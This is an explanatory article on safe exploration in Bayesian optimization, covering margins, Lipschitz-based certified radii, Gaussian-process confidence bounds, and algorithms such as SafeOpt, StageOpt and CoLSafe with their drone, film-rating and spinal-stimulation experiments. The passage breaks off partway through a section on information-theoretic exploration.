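# How closeness to unsafe parameters is measured in safe exploration

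## What does it mean for a parameter to be close to unsafe?

Safe exploration is the branch of machine learning and control engineering that deals with learning by trial when a bad trial can harm equipment or patients. Someone must tune the settings of a robot or a medical stimulator, and can usually find the best values only by running the device. Some values cause crashes or injuries, and nobody knows beforehand exactly which. A safe exploration method therefore starts from a setting known to be harmless, tries others that there is reason to think are safe, and uses the results to work outwards. It needs some measure of how near a setting is to the harmful ones. Several measures are in use, and because they rest on different assumptions, they can give different answers for the same setting.

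Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned the position controller of a small four-rotor drone in flight. The controller had two gains, which set how strongly the drone reacted to its position error and to its velocity. In each trial the drone had to move one metre and was scored on how well it did so over five seconds. Both gains could range from −0.6 to 0.1, which the experimenters divided into 10,000 combinations. They started at (−0.4, −0.4), where the drone flew poorly but stayed stable. Lower gains made it unstable, and positive gains were certain to crash it.

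The drone never scored below the safety level in 30 trials. Ordinary Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past trials to pick the next one, has no safety rule. Its first trial would have been (0.1, 0.1), an unstable controller, because the model was least certain there. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers 110 hardware studies, credits the drone work with bringing safe Bayesian optimization into control and robotics.

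### Parameters, margins and distances

A *parameter*, written θ, is a setting that the learner chooses before a trial. It can be one number or several; in the drone study it is the pair of gains. The *safety function* g assigns each θ a number that measures how safely a trial with θ runs. The learner does not know g and can only measure it, with noise, by running trials. A parameter is safe if g(θ) ≥ h, where h is the *threshold*. The *safe set* contains every parameter for which the true value of g is at least h, and the *unsafe set* contains the rest.

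The designer chooses what g measures. The drone study used the performance score itself, because an unstable drone scores badly if the run lasts long enough. The threshold was slightly below the score of the starting gains, since a threshold equal to that score would have left no room to declare any neighbouring setting safe. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, later separated safety from performance, because an aggressive controller can track its target well on average and still overshoot. One of their examples of a safety function is the smallest gap between a robot and an obstacle during a trial. That gap is a physical distance, but here it is a value of g, and it does not measure how far apart two controller settings are.

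The *margin* of a parameter θ is g(θ) − h, the amount by which its safety value exceeds the threshold. The margin has the same units as the safety function, which are metres of clearance in the obstacle case and points of score in the drone case. A parameter with a small margin is close to unsafe in *outcome*.

Measuring closeness in *parameters* also requires a *metric*, a rule d that assigns a distance to any two parameters. For a single gain, the obvious metric is the absolute difference between two values. For two gains, one could use the straight-line distance in the plane, but that assumes a change of 0.1 in one gain matters as much as a change of 0.1 in the other. Given a metric, the distance from θ to the unsafe set is the distance to the nearest unsafe parameter, or to the nearest point on the set's boundary if the set excludes its boundary.

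The margin says how much worse an outcome could get before it counted as unsafe, and the distance says how far someone could move the setting before that happened. The link between the two is the steepness of g. A *Lipschitz constant* L puts a ceiling on steepness: for every pair of parameters, the values of g differ by at most L times the distance between them,

|g(θ) − g(θ′)| ≤ L · d(θ, θ′).

Any number larger than a valid L is also valid, though less informative. The inequality must hold over the whole range, including parts where the learner has never run a trial, so a few measurements cannot establish it.

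### Estimating a function from a few trials

After 30 trials on a grid of 10,000 combinations, nearly all of the drone's settings were still untried. Most methods in this field estimate g at untried parameters with a *Gaussian process* (GP), a statistical model that treats the values of g at different parameters as correlated random quantities. The engineer specifies the correlations with a function called the kernel, k(θ, θ′), which is high for parameters expected to behave alike and falls as they move apart. In the drone study, the kernel's length-scale was 0.05 for each gain, reflecting a belief that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could alter performance a great deal.

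From the kernel and the measurements, the GP yields two numbers at every θ: a mean μ(θ), the best estimate of g there, and a standard deviation σ(θ), which measures how uncertain that estimate is. The formulas are

μ(θ) = k(θ)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(θ) = k(θ, θ) − k(θ)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(θ)

where y lists the measurements, K holds the kernel values among the parameters already tried, k(θ) holds the kernel values between θ and those parameters, I is the identity matrix, and s² is the variance of the measurement noise. The second formula does not contain y. With a fixed kernel, the uncertainty depends on where the learner has measured and not on what it found.

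Suppose the GP starts with mean 0 and variance 1 everywhere, the noise variance is 0.01, and a single trial returns the value 2. At an untried setting whose kernel correlation with the tried one is 0.9, the mean is about 1.78 and the standard deviation is 0.44. Farther away, where the correlation is 0.5, the mean drops to 0.99 and the standard deviation rises to 0.87, so both are closer to their starting values of 0 and 1.

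*Confidence bounds* turn these two numbers into a range for g. The lower bound l and the upper bound u are

mean ± β standard deviations, or l(θ) = μ(θ) − βσ(θ) and u(θ) = μ(θ) + βσ(θ).

With β = 2, the range is 0.89 to 2.67 for the nearer setting and −0.74 to 2.72 for the farther one. If the threshold is 0, the learner can classify the nearer setting as safe but must not try the farther one, even though its best estimate for that setting is also well above the threshold.

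The multiplier β carries much of the weight. A safety guarantee needs g to lie between the bounds at every parameter and after every trial, all at once, with a probability of at least 1 − δ for some small δ that the user picks. A bound that is right 95 per cent of the time at each single parameter does not deliver that. A formula that Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe as the most common one in the theory is

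β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Here R describes the size of the noise, and γ measures the most the trials so far could have revealed about g. B is an upper bound on the *RKHS norm* of g, where RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the family of functions that a given kernel can build. The drone study simply set β to 2.

The RKHS norm measures how complicated a function is relative to the chosen kernel. If a function is a sum of kernel-shaped bumps centered at parameters θᵢ, with positive or negative weights αᵢ, its squared norm is the sum of αᵢαⱼk(θᵢ, θⱼ) over all i and j. The norm is large when the function changes sharply between parameters that are highly correlated under the kernel. Suppose a function equals +1 at one parameter and −1 at another, and k(θ, θ) = 1. If the correlation between the two parameters is 0, the norm can be as low as about 1.4. If the correlation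 is 0.9, the two bumps nearly cancel, so the function needs large opposing weights and its norm is at least about 4.5.

So the GP still needs outside knowledge about how fast g can change. A Lipschitz constant expresses this knowledge as a maximum slope, which is easier to picture than a norm bound, because the norm is defined relative to a kernel. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers cannot currently derive a norm bound from the knowledge they usually have. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) describes estimating a Lipschitz constant as similarly difficult. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, explain that a loose norm bound makes the learner overcautious, while one that is too low can lead it to run unsafe trials.

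### The true edge and the certified edge

The edge of the safe set is where g crosses the threshold. This edge is a property of the equipment, and its location is unknown. The learner can, however, compute the *certified set*, which contains the parameters it can currently show to be safe under its assumptions. In the drone study, these were the gains whose lower confidence bound l(θ) reached the threshold. The edge of the certified set moves as measurements come in.

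Suppose the true safe range of a gain runs from 1 to 8, and the learner has so far certified the range from 2 to 6. A setting of 6 is at the edge of the certified range but 2 units from the edge of the true safe range. A setting of 7.8 is also safe, though much closer to being unsafe, and the learner may not try it because it has not been certified. If the next few trials extend the certified range to 7, the setting of 6 will be 1 unit from the certified edge, even though the equipment has not changed.

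As long as the assumptions hold, the certified set stays inside the safe set. If the kernel is wrong or β is too small, the certified set can include unsafe parameters, and the learner can't detect this from the computed numbers. The certified set also doesn't always grow to fill the safe set. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) therefore defines a reachable set, which contains everything a learner could certify, step by step from its starting point, if it could measure g only up to some fixed error. Safe settings on the far side of an unsafe gap may lie permanently outside the reachable set, so a safe method can be guaranteed to find only the best reachable drone controller, which may be worse than the best one that exists.

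### Danger and opportunity

A parameter may be worth avoiding because it is close to the unsafe set. For example, an engineer choosing the gains a drone will use from now on has reason to avoid settings next to that set, since wear or a change in payload could slightly shift the drone's behaviour. The relevant distance here is to the set's true edge, because that is where harm begins.

Closeness can also be a reason to measure a parameter. A trial near the edge of the certified set may raise the lower bound for settings just outside it enough to certify them, while a trial deep inside the set confirms what the learner already knows. A certified parameter whose measurement might let the learner certify new ones is called an *expander*. SafeOpt, the algorithm Sui and colleagues introduced, always tries the most uncertain candidate among the expanders and the settings that might be the best.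 In their tests on 100 random functions with 100 random starting points each, SafeOpt did better on average than a greedier rule that picked the certified setting with the highest upper bound. In some runs, the greedier rule got stuck at a local optimum because it never expanded from unpromising settings just above the threshold.

For this second purpose, the relevant edge is the certified one, because measurements can move only that edge. In the case above, setting 6 is a good choice for a trial and fairly safe to keep using. The two uses differ most while the certified set is small. Late in the process, when the certified edge has reached the true one, the same settings are both the least certain and the most at risk.

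Closeness to the edge of the certified set is only a proxy for how much a measurement would reveal about the parameters outside it. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) instead scores each certified parameter directly by how much a measurement there would reveal about whether some other parameter is safe. This rule also often selects parameters near the edge, but it does not require a definition of "near".

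### A running example

A made-up safety function with one parameter makes it possible to compare the measures on equal terms. Let θ run from 0 to 10, let the threshold h be 0, and let

g(θ) = 0.5(θ − 1) for θ up to 7, and g(θ) = 3 − 3(θ − 7) above 7.

The function rises to a peak of 3 at θ = 7, then falls six times as steeply. It crosses the threshold at θ = 1 and θ = 8, so the safe set is [1, 8]. The smallest valid Lipschitz constant for the whole range is 3, the steepness of the falling side. Distance is the absolute difference between two values of θ.

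| θ | Margin | True distance to the unsafe set |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 (setting A) | 1 | 2 |
| 4.5 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| 7 (setting B) | 3 | 1 |
| 7.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Setting A has a third of B's margin but twice its distance, so A is closer to unsafe when measured by outcome and B is closer when measured by distance. Both rankings are valid because they address different risks. B is the better choice if a gust of wind might knock a point or two off the safety value. A is better if the setting itself might drift or someone might enter it slightly wrong, because B is one unit from a steep drop. The two measures also give different safest settings, which are 7 by margin and 4.5 (the midpoint of the safe range) by distance.

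Comparing measures also requires a cut-off. In this example, a safe setting counts as *risky* if its distance from the unsafe set is less than 0.5 under the measure in use. By true distance, which a real learner could not compute, the risky settings are those in [1, 1.5) and (7.5, 8]. The margin is below 0.25 throughout the first interval but reaches almost 1.5 in the second.

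## How does a Lipschitz constant turn a safety margin into a distance?

A margin has the units of the safety function, and a Lipschitz constant has the units of safety value per unit of distance. Dividing the first by the second therefore gives a distance. The quotient (g(θ) − h)/L is the *certified radius* of θ, and no unsafe parameter can lie within it. The proof takes three lines. Let θ′ be any unsafe parameter. Then

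g(θ) − h < g(θ) − g(θ′), because g(θ′) is below h;

g(θ) − g(θ′) ≤ L · d(θ, θ′), because L is a valid Lipschitz constant;

so d(θ, θ′) > (g(θ) − h)/L.

This holds for every unsafe θ′, so the certified radius never exceeds the true distance to the unsafe set. It is often much shorter, because L limits the slope everywhere and g may fall more slowly between θ and the edge of that set. But knowing only g(θ) and L doesn't justify a longer radius, because g might fall at the maximum rate in every direction and reach the threshold exactly at the certified radius.

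The idea predates its use in safe exploration. Fiedler and colleagues note that global optimization algorithms routinely assume a known Lipschitz constant. They also credit Milanese and Novara (2004) with popularizing a method in control engineering that uses such a constant and a limit on the noise to bound a fitted model's error.

### The radius on the running example

With h = 0 and L = 3, the certified radius is a third of the margin.

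| θ | Certified radius | True distance to the unsafe set |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 3 (setting A) | 0.33 | 2 |
| 4.5 | 0.58 | 3.5 |
| 7 (setting B) | 1 | 1 |
| 7.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Setting B is at the top of the steep side, where the function falls at a rate of 3, so its radius equals its true distance. Setting A is on the gentle side, where the slope is 0.5, so its radius is a sixth of its true distance.

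The 0.5 rule now flags every safe setting with a margin below 1.5, which means [1, 4) and (7.5, 8]. The interval on the steep side is the same as under true distance. On the gentle side, it grows from [1, 1.5) to [1, 4), and the extra 2.5 units, all false alarms, make up more than a third of the safe range. With a valid L, a rule based on the radius can flag settings that are far from danger, but it also flags every setting that true distance would flag.

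The certified radius has the units of a distance, but it ranks settings exactly as the margin does because every margin is divided by the same constant. B is still ahead of A, and 7 is still the safest setting. An engineer who looks for the largest certified radius will not find the setting with the most room around it.

A local bound on the slope would make the radius more accurate. If the engineer also knew that the slope never exceeds 0.5 for θ below 7, the radius of A would be 1/0.5 = 2, which is the correct distance.

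### SafeOpt, step by step

The radius depends on g(θ), which a learner never knows exactly, so SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, uses the confidence bounds instead. In their version, g measures both reward and safety, so the aim is to find the highest value of g without ever running a trial where g falls below the threshold h. The user supplies a finite list of candidate settings, a kernel, a Lipschitz constant, the threshold and a *seed set* of one or more settings known to be safe.

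1. The GP produces an interval for g at every setting, and SafeOpt keeps only the part that overlaps with the interval from the round before. Lower bounds therefore never fall and upper bounds never rise, so a certified setting stays certified.
2. A setting θ′ joins the certified set if some already certified θ satisfies l(θ) − L · d(θ, θ′) ≥ h.
3. A certified θ counts as an expander if at least one uncertified θ′ satisfies u(θ) − L · d(θ, θ′) ≥ h.
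4. A certified θ counts as a possible best setting if its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the certified set.
5. Among the expanders and the possible best settings, SafeOpt runs a trial at the one with the widest interval between l and u, then adds the result to the GP's data.

The inequalities in steps 2 and 3 both rearrange into a radius equal to a margin above h divided by L. The lower bound certifies every setting within (l(θ) − h)/L of a certified θ. The upper bound makes that θ an expander, and so a candidate for a trial, if an uncertified setting lies within (u(θ) − h)/L of it. As long as the confidence bounds hold, the true certified radius lies between these two radii. The candidate with the widest interval in step 5 is also the one whose two radii differ most.

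A setting can enter the certified set even though its own lower confidence bound is below the threshold. If l(θ) = 1.5, h = 0 and L = 3, then any setting 0.4 away from θ has a value of at least 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, however uncertain the GP is there. (SafeOpt can also certify a setting by its own lower bound, without using L.)

### A worked expander

Suppose that in the running example the learner has certified [2, 6] and is considering θ = 5.4, where l = 1.5 and u = 2.7. These bounds give radii of 0.5 and 0.9, and the edge of the certified set is 0.6 away. The lower bound is enough to certify settings up to 5.9, all of which the learner has already certified. The upper bound would be enough to certify settings up to 6.3, which is beyond the edge, so 5.4 is an expander.

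Whether trials at 5.4 enlarge the certified set depends on the true value there, which is 2.2. As the learner repeats the trial, the lower bound should climb towards 2.2. Once it passes 1.8, the certified set starts to grow, and it can reach almost 6.13. If the true value were 1.7 instead, the upper bound would eventually drop below 1.8, and 5.4 would be removed from the list of expanders without any parameters having been added to the certified set.

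If L is 6 instead, which is also a valid constant for this function, and the certified set stays the same, the radii shrink to 0.25 and 0.45. Neither reaches the edge, so 5.4 is no longer an expander. With a cautious L, each certified setting therefore certifies fewer neighbours, and fewer settings qualify for the trials that would extend the set.

### How far certification can get

Sui and colleagues build the reachable set with a *reachability operator*. Given a set S of settings already certified, the operator R adds every setting that a learner could certify next if it knew g on S to within an error ε:

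R(S) = S together with every θ for which some θ′ in S satisfies g(θ′) − ε − L · d(θ′, θ) ≥ h.

This is the certified radius again, with ε subtracted from the margin. The reachable set is the result of applying R repeatedly, starting from the seed set, until the set stops changing.

In the running example, with A as the only seed, L = 3 and ε = 0, the first application of R adds 0.33 on each side. The upward steps lengthen as the margin grows, and the set reaches its upper limit of 8 after nine applications. Each downward step covers a sixth of the remaining distance to 1, so the set approaches 1 but never reaches it.

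With ε = 0.3, the process stops sooner. It reaches 7.9 on the steep side (0.1 short of the edge) and 1.6 on the gentle side (0.6 short). The same measurement error leaves a larger gap where the function crosses the threshold more slowly.

The spacing of the candidate list matters too. If the settings are 0.1 apart, the downward expansion stops at 2.1, because the radius there is 0.083, too small to reach the next setting. With L = 6 it stops at 2.7. In this example, a larger L would only slow the expansion on a continuous range, but on a grid it also makes the reachable set smaller.

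### What the theorem guarantees

The SafeOpt theorem requires safe seeds, a valid L, a bounded RKHS norm for g, bounded zero-mean noise, and a large enough multiplier β. Under these conditions, it guarantees with joint probability at least 1 − δ that every trial is safe and that, after a finite number of trials, the value of the certified setting with the highest lower bound is within ε of the best value in the reachable set.

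The second part follows from how SafeOpt picks trials. While the certified set stays the same, repeated trials keep narrowing the widest interval among the candidates. If every expander's interval is narrower than ε, then l(θ) is greater than g(θ) − ε at each expander, so the lower bound certifies at least as much as the operator R would. The certified set then either grows in the next round or already contains the whole reachable set.

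The required number of trials t is the smallest that satisfies

t/(β²γ) ≥ C(N + 1)/ε²,

where N is the number of settings reachable with ε = 0, C depends only on the noise, and γ, as before, measures the most that the trials could have revealed about g. Halving ε makes the right-hand side four times as large. L does not appear in the formula, and it affects the count only through N.

In the notation used here, the theorem requires β² = 2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ), where B bounds the RKHS norm. At the tenth trial, with δ = 0.05 and γ = 1, β is about 211 even if B is ignored. The bounds would then lie 211 standard deviations on either side of the mean, and a learner with intervals that wide would be unlikely to certify anything as safe. Sui and colleagues did not report the exact settings of their experiments, and Fiedler and colleagues infer from the descriptions that they used some rule of thumb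 instead. The experiments therefore test the procedure under settings that the theorem does not cover.

### SafeOpt's experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB and Safe-UCB. GP-UCB picks the setting with the highest upper bound and has no safety rule. Safe-UCB, the greedier safe rule mentioned earlier, certifies settings the same way SafeOpt does.

The random functions in the first test came from a GP over two parameters, on a 50 by 50 grid, and each run lasted 100 trials. To get L, the experimenters drew several random functions from the same GP and looked at how steep they were. This is possible in a simulation, where the source of the functions is known, but it does not give a strict maximum, since another draw can be steeper.

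SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely tried a setting below the threshold. GP-UCB did so in a noticeable share of its trials. It found values better than the best safely reachable one because it could pass through unsafe settings to get to them.

The second test used MovieLens-100k, a public collection of ratings that 943 people gave to 1,682 films. Here a "parameter" is a film, and an unsafe trial is a recommendation that the user rates below the average of all ratings. The experimenters summarized each film by 20 numbers computed from other users' ratings and modelled a new user's rating as a weighted sum of those numbers. Each algorithm made 300 recommendations, choosing only from films that the user had rated.

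For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top score, SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which scored above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, scored below it. Across users, GP-UCB made its first unsafe choice much sooner than SafeOpt or Safe-UCB, and SafeOpt covered slightly more films than Safe-UCB.

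The third test used recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries. Researchers had stimulated the spinal cord through implanted electrodes and measured muscle activity in the hind limbs. The data covered 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations, and four numbers gave the positions of each configuration's positive and negative electrodes. Responses had to stay above a threshold, since bad configurations set back rehabilitation and often cause pain. GP-UCB soon chose an unsafe configuration. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB explored a large part of the reachable set, and their choices produced a higher average response than GP-UCB's.

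Sui and colleagues give no value of L for the films or the rats. In the film model, if a rating is a weighted sum of a film's 20 numbers, the smallest valid L is the length of the user's vector of weights, so users with stronger tastes need a larger L.

The experiments support the general approach of certifying a setting before trying it. They are weaker evidence for the certified radius in particular. The two safe algorithms used the same certification rule and the only other algorithm tested had none, so no comparison isolates the effect of the Lipschitz constant.

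### StageOpt: expanding first, optimizing later

SafeOpt switches between extending the certified set and searching it for the best setting, depending on which candidate has the widest interval. Comparing these widths makes little sense when reward and safety are different quantities, such as gripping force and temperature. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) separates the two tasks. Its algorithm, StageOpt, first tries only expanders, always choosing the most uncertain one. Once every expander's interval is narrower than a chosen tolerance, it runs an ordinary optimizer inside the certified set.

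StageOpt also allows several safety functions, each with its own threshold and Lipschitz constant, and a setting must meet every threshold. Converting the margins to distances puts their different units on one scale. Suppose a setting has a temperature margin of 10 degrees with L = 20 degrees per unit, and a force margin of 2 newtons with L = 10 newtons per unit. The radii are 0.5 and 0.2, so force is the tighter limit, and only settings within 0.2 of this one are certain to be safe. But when StageOpt picks the most uncertain expander, it compares the raw widths of the intervals, so its choice depends on the units of each safety function.

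In simulations, StageOpt enlarged the certified set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. The simulations used a 25 by 25 grid and 30 combinations of random functions, with ten starting points for each combination. StageOpt's first stage ended when the set had not grown for ten trials, or after 80 trials at the latest.

The StageOpt team also ran 564 trials over ten weeks with a patient paralysed in all four limbs, looking for spinal stimulation patterns that would help the patient grip. Physicians were confident that the algorithm had covered the whole safe region between trials 300 and 400. It chose no unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials its patterns outperformed the best the physicians had found. This was a much harder test than replaying recorded data, although it involved only one person. The result is also hard to attribute to the Lipschitz rule, because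 Sui and colleagues describe a variant of StageOpt that drops L for real applications where a good estimate is difficult to obtain.

### Expanders when L grows without limit

Expanders lie near the edge of the certified set, at a distance that depends on L. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) examines the limiting case of this dependence for a vehicle exploring an area with unknown obstacles. The unknown function therefore assigns a safety value to each of the vehicle's states, and the threshold is 0.

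The method starts with the states whose own lower confidence bound, l, is at least 0. It then uses a Lipschitz constant, L, to add any state for which a neighbour's lower bound, minus L times the distance between them, is still at least 0. The expanders are the states in this enlarged set with l ≤ 0 that the vehicle can safely reach and return from. Except where l = 0, these states are certified only because of L. In SafeOpt, an expander is instead a setting whose upper bound, if it were the true value, would certify a new setting as safe.

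On this definition, the expanders form a band just outside the line where l = 0. As L increases, the neighbourhood that can be certified safe from each state gets smaller and the band gets thinner. When L grows without limit, the enlarged set shrinks to the original one and the band shrinks to that set's boundary. Prajapat and colleagues prove that measuring in the band until every interval there is narrower than ε is enough to explore everything the vehicle can safely reach at that accuracy. In the limit, the vehicle therefore only needs to measure along the boundary.

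SafeOpt behaves differently in the same limit because it works on a finite list of settings. If neighbouring settings are 0.1 apart, the threshold is 0 and no upper bound exceeds 3, then any L above 30 leaves SafeOpt with no expanders. Step 5 can then pick only settings that might be the best, so SafeOpt stops searching for new safe ones.

The proof for the vehicle improves on SafeOpt's theorem in two more ways. The limit on the number of measurements does not depend on how finely the space is divided, and the vehicle may measure at any permitted state where the interval is at least ε wide, instead of having to travel to the most uncertain one. In 40 simulated runs across ten random environments, every variant explored the full safe region without a violation. The variant that used L, which was given the true Lipschitz constant, finished sooner.

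### Replacing the Gaussian process

SafeOpt needs two assumptions about how fast g can change: a norm bound for the GP and a Lipschitz constant for the radii. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (Baumann, Kowalczyk et al., 2023) drops the norm bound. It estimates g(θ) with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of the measurements taken within a fixed distance λ (the bandwidth) of θ, usually with more weight on nearer ones.

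Every measurement in the average comes from a setting within λ of θ, where the true value differs from g(θ) by at most Lλ. The weighted average of these true values is therefore also within Lλ of g(θ). Noise adds a second term to the error bound, and this term shrinks as nearby measurements accumulate. The resulting algorithm, CoLSafe, uses these bounds in SafeOpt's rules for certified settings and expanders.

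Putting the new lower bound into the certified radius shows what the simplification costs:

radius = (estimate − h − noise term)/L − λ.

The bandwidth λ is subtracted from the radius, and further trials at the same λ do not reduce this loss. With λ = 0.5 in the running example, setting A has a radius of 0.33 − 0.5, which is negative, so A cannot be used to certify any neighbour as safe. Even with unlimited noise-free trials, a learner that starts from B would stop expanding at 4 and 7.5 if its estimates matched the true values. Under the 0.5 rule, the settings it leaves out are the risky ones. A smaller λ moves these limits outwards, but fewer measurements count towards each average and the noise term grows.

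The weighted average is faster to compute than a GP. Computing time for a GP grows with the cube of the number of measurements, while for the weighted average it grows in proportion to that number, or more slowly if the data are sorted in advance. Baumann and colleagues tuned two controller parameters on a simulated robot arm with seven joints, using L = 1.75 and λ = 0.5. After 410 trials, CoLSafe and SafeOpt had both found better settings than the initial one. CoLSafe took 12.5 seconds on a laptop to choose the last trial and SafeOpt took more than an hour, though SafeOpt had explored a larger region. A follow-up, *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025), adds a guarantee about the quality of the setting that CoLSafe finds.

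The norm bound can also be used without L. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) uses SafeOpt's expander rule but replaces L with the RKHS norm of g, and d with a distance computed from the kernel. If k(θ, θ) = 1 everywhere, that distance is √(2 − 2k(θ, θ′)), so two settings are close when the kernel treats them as highly correlated. Two values of g can't differ by more than the norm times this distance, so the norm bound is itself a Lipschitz constant when the kernel measures distance. For a correlation of 0.9 the distance is 0.45, and a function that goes from +1 to −1 between two such settings must have a norm of at least 2/0.45, or about 4.5, the figure given earlier.

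## Can a statistical model judge closeness without a Lipschitz constant?

A learner can certify a setting without using L at all if the GP's lower confidence bound there reaches the threshold. Sui and colleagues point this out after presenting their theorem. In their modified rule, a setting θ′ joins the certified set if some certified θ satisfies

max{l(θ) − L · d(θ, θ′), l(θ′)} ≥ h.

The first term is the Lipschitz rule, the second is the setting's own lower bound, and either is enough to certify the setting as safe. A version of the SafeOpt theorem still holds, but it allows for more trials because the limit now depends on the length of the whole candidate list instead of the number of reachable settings. Sui and colleagues add that L can be set to infinity in practice. The first term then certifies nothing new, so new settings are certified only by their own lower bounds.

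If L is infinite or very large, SafeOpt has no expanders and would stop searching for new safe settings. A method that relies on the GP alone therefore needs another definition of an expander.

### The probability of violation

Certification by the GP alone comes with its own measure of closeness. According to the GP, g(θ) follows a normal distribution with mean μ(θ) and standard deviation σ(θ). The *probability of violation* is the part of that distribution below the threshold:

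p(θ) = Φ((h − μ(θ))/σ(θ)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. The result depends only on the estimated margin, counted in standard deviations.

In the running example, suppose that a learner has run several trials near setting A and none near setting B, and that its best estimates happen to equal the true values.

| Setting | Mean | Standard deviation | Margin in standard deviations | Probability of violation | Lower bound (β = 2) |
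|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (θ = 3) | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | about 3 in 10 million | 0.6 |
| B (θ = 7) | 3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | about 3 in 100 | −0.2 |

Only A is certified. B has three times A's margin and certified radius, but the learner has too little information about B to run a trial there.

The last two columns express the same test. A lower bound reaches the threshold exactly when the estimated margin is at least β standard deviations, which means p(θ) is at most Φ(−β). With β = 2, that limit is 2.3 per cent. B is slightly above it, and would pass if its standard deviation fell to 1.5.

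A is also farther from the unsafe set than B, but the probabilities match that order only because of where the learner happened to run its trials. Suppose it had instead tried θ = 7.8 until the standard deviation there was 0.02. The margin of 0.6 would be 30 standard deviations and the probability of violation almost zero, although the unsafe set begins only 0.2 away. At 4.5, the setting farthest from the unsafe set, a mean of 1.75 and a standard deviation of 1 would give a probability of 4 per cent, too high for certification. With enough trials everywhere, the probability would approach 0 wherever the safety value is above the threshold and 1 wherever it is below, so it would no longer rank the safe settings.

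The probability of violation is therefore a good guide to whether the next trial at θ is likely to be safe, given what the learner knows, but it does not measure how far θ could drift before becoming unsafe or how bad a violation would be.

### Expanders from an imagined measurement

Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant for their drone because it was one more number to tune. They certify a setting θ if its own lower bound reaches the threshold, then test each certified θ for expansion as follows.

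1. Imagine that a noise-free trial at θ returns u(θ), the most favourable value within the confidence bounds.
2. Refit the GP with this artificial measurement added to the real ones.
3. Count the uncertified settings θ′ whose new lower bound, l₊(θ′), is at least h. If there is at least one, θ is an expander.

The GP formulas reduce this test to a short expression. Let ρ be the correlation between g(θ) and g(θ′) that remains after the trials so far. Then

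l₊(θ′) = μ(θ′) + βσ(θ′)(ρ − √(1 − ρ²)).

The candidate θ affects the lower bound of θ′ only through their correlation ρ. Under the Lipschitz rule, θ can certify θ′ if the distance between them is small enough for the margin at θ. Under the GP rule, it can do so if their values are positively correlated under the model. A correlation of 0 leaves the lower bound of θ′ unchanged, a correlation of about 0.71 raises it to the old mean, and a correlation of 1 raises it to the old upper bound.

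In the earlier example of a GP with a single trial, the learner could certify the nearer of two untried settings (mean 1.78, standard deviation 0.44) but not the farther one (mean 0.99, standard deviation 0.87), whose lower bound of −0.74 was below the threshold of 0. Suppose the kernel correlation between these two settings is 0.77, as a bell-shaped kernel gives when both lie on the same side of the tried one. Their correlation after the trial, ρ, is then 0.85. An imagined result of 2.67 at the nearer setting would raise the farther one's mean to 2.46 and cut its standard deviation to 0.46. Its lower bound would rise to 1.54, above the threshold, so the nearer setting is an expander. Repeating the original trial would be much less useful, because little uncertainty remains about the value there. Even the most favourable result would raise the farther setting's lower bound only to −0.64.

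On a fine grid, many certified settings pass the test, because any positive correlation raises the lower bound a little, and a small increase is enough to certify a setting just outside the certified set. SafeOpt then chooses among the expanders by its other rule, which selects the candidate with the widest interval. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the most uncertain settings usually lie on the boundary of the certified set.

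Refitting the GP for every certified setting takes a lot of computing time, and only one setting can be tried next. The program therefore skips any setting whose interval is no wider than the widest interval among the settings that might be best. It checks the rest from the widest interval to the narrowest and stops at the first expander.

### What the drone did

The first three of the 30 drone trials stayed close to the starting gains, because the Gaussian process needed data there to establish a region of safe settings. The next trials spread out in coarse steps and enlarged that region, and the last ones clustered around the best gains found so far. The final controller moved the drone to its target quickly and smoothly.

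Under linear control theory, the performance surface would be quadratic. The surface that the GP estimated was similar but not identical. Berkenkamp and colleagues attribute the difference to the drone's nonlinear dynamics and to the manufacturer's on-board controller, whose workings they did not know. A method that needed an accurate model of the drone would have had trouble here.

The experiment shows that GP-only certification can work on real hardware. The team reported a single sequence of trials and did not fly the drone with the original SafeOpt, so the results do not show whether the new expander rule is better than the Lipschitz one.

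Dropping L still leaves an assumption about steepness. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that their kernel implies, with high probability, that g has some Lipschitz constant, whose size depends on the length-scale and on the variance assumed before the first trial. The engineer still has to choose those two numbers. They advise choosing cautiously, with short length-scales and large variances, although this requires more trials.

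### Scoring a trial by what it reveals

The imagined measurement is the most favourable one possible, and the test gives only a yes or a no. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022), Bottero, Luis and colleagues replaced this test with a score that averages over all the results a trial might give. Their method, Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration (ISE), certifies each setting by that setting's own lower bound, as the drone method does, but chooses the next trial differently.

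ISE defines an indicator for each setting z, which equals 1 if z is safe and 0 if it is not. The uncertainty about the indicator is its *entropy*,

H(z) = −p(z) ln p(z) − (1 − p(z)) ln(1 − p(z)),

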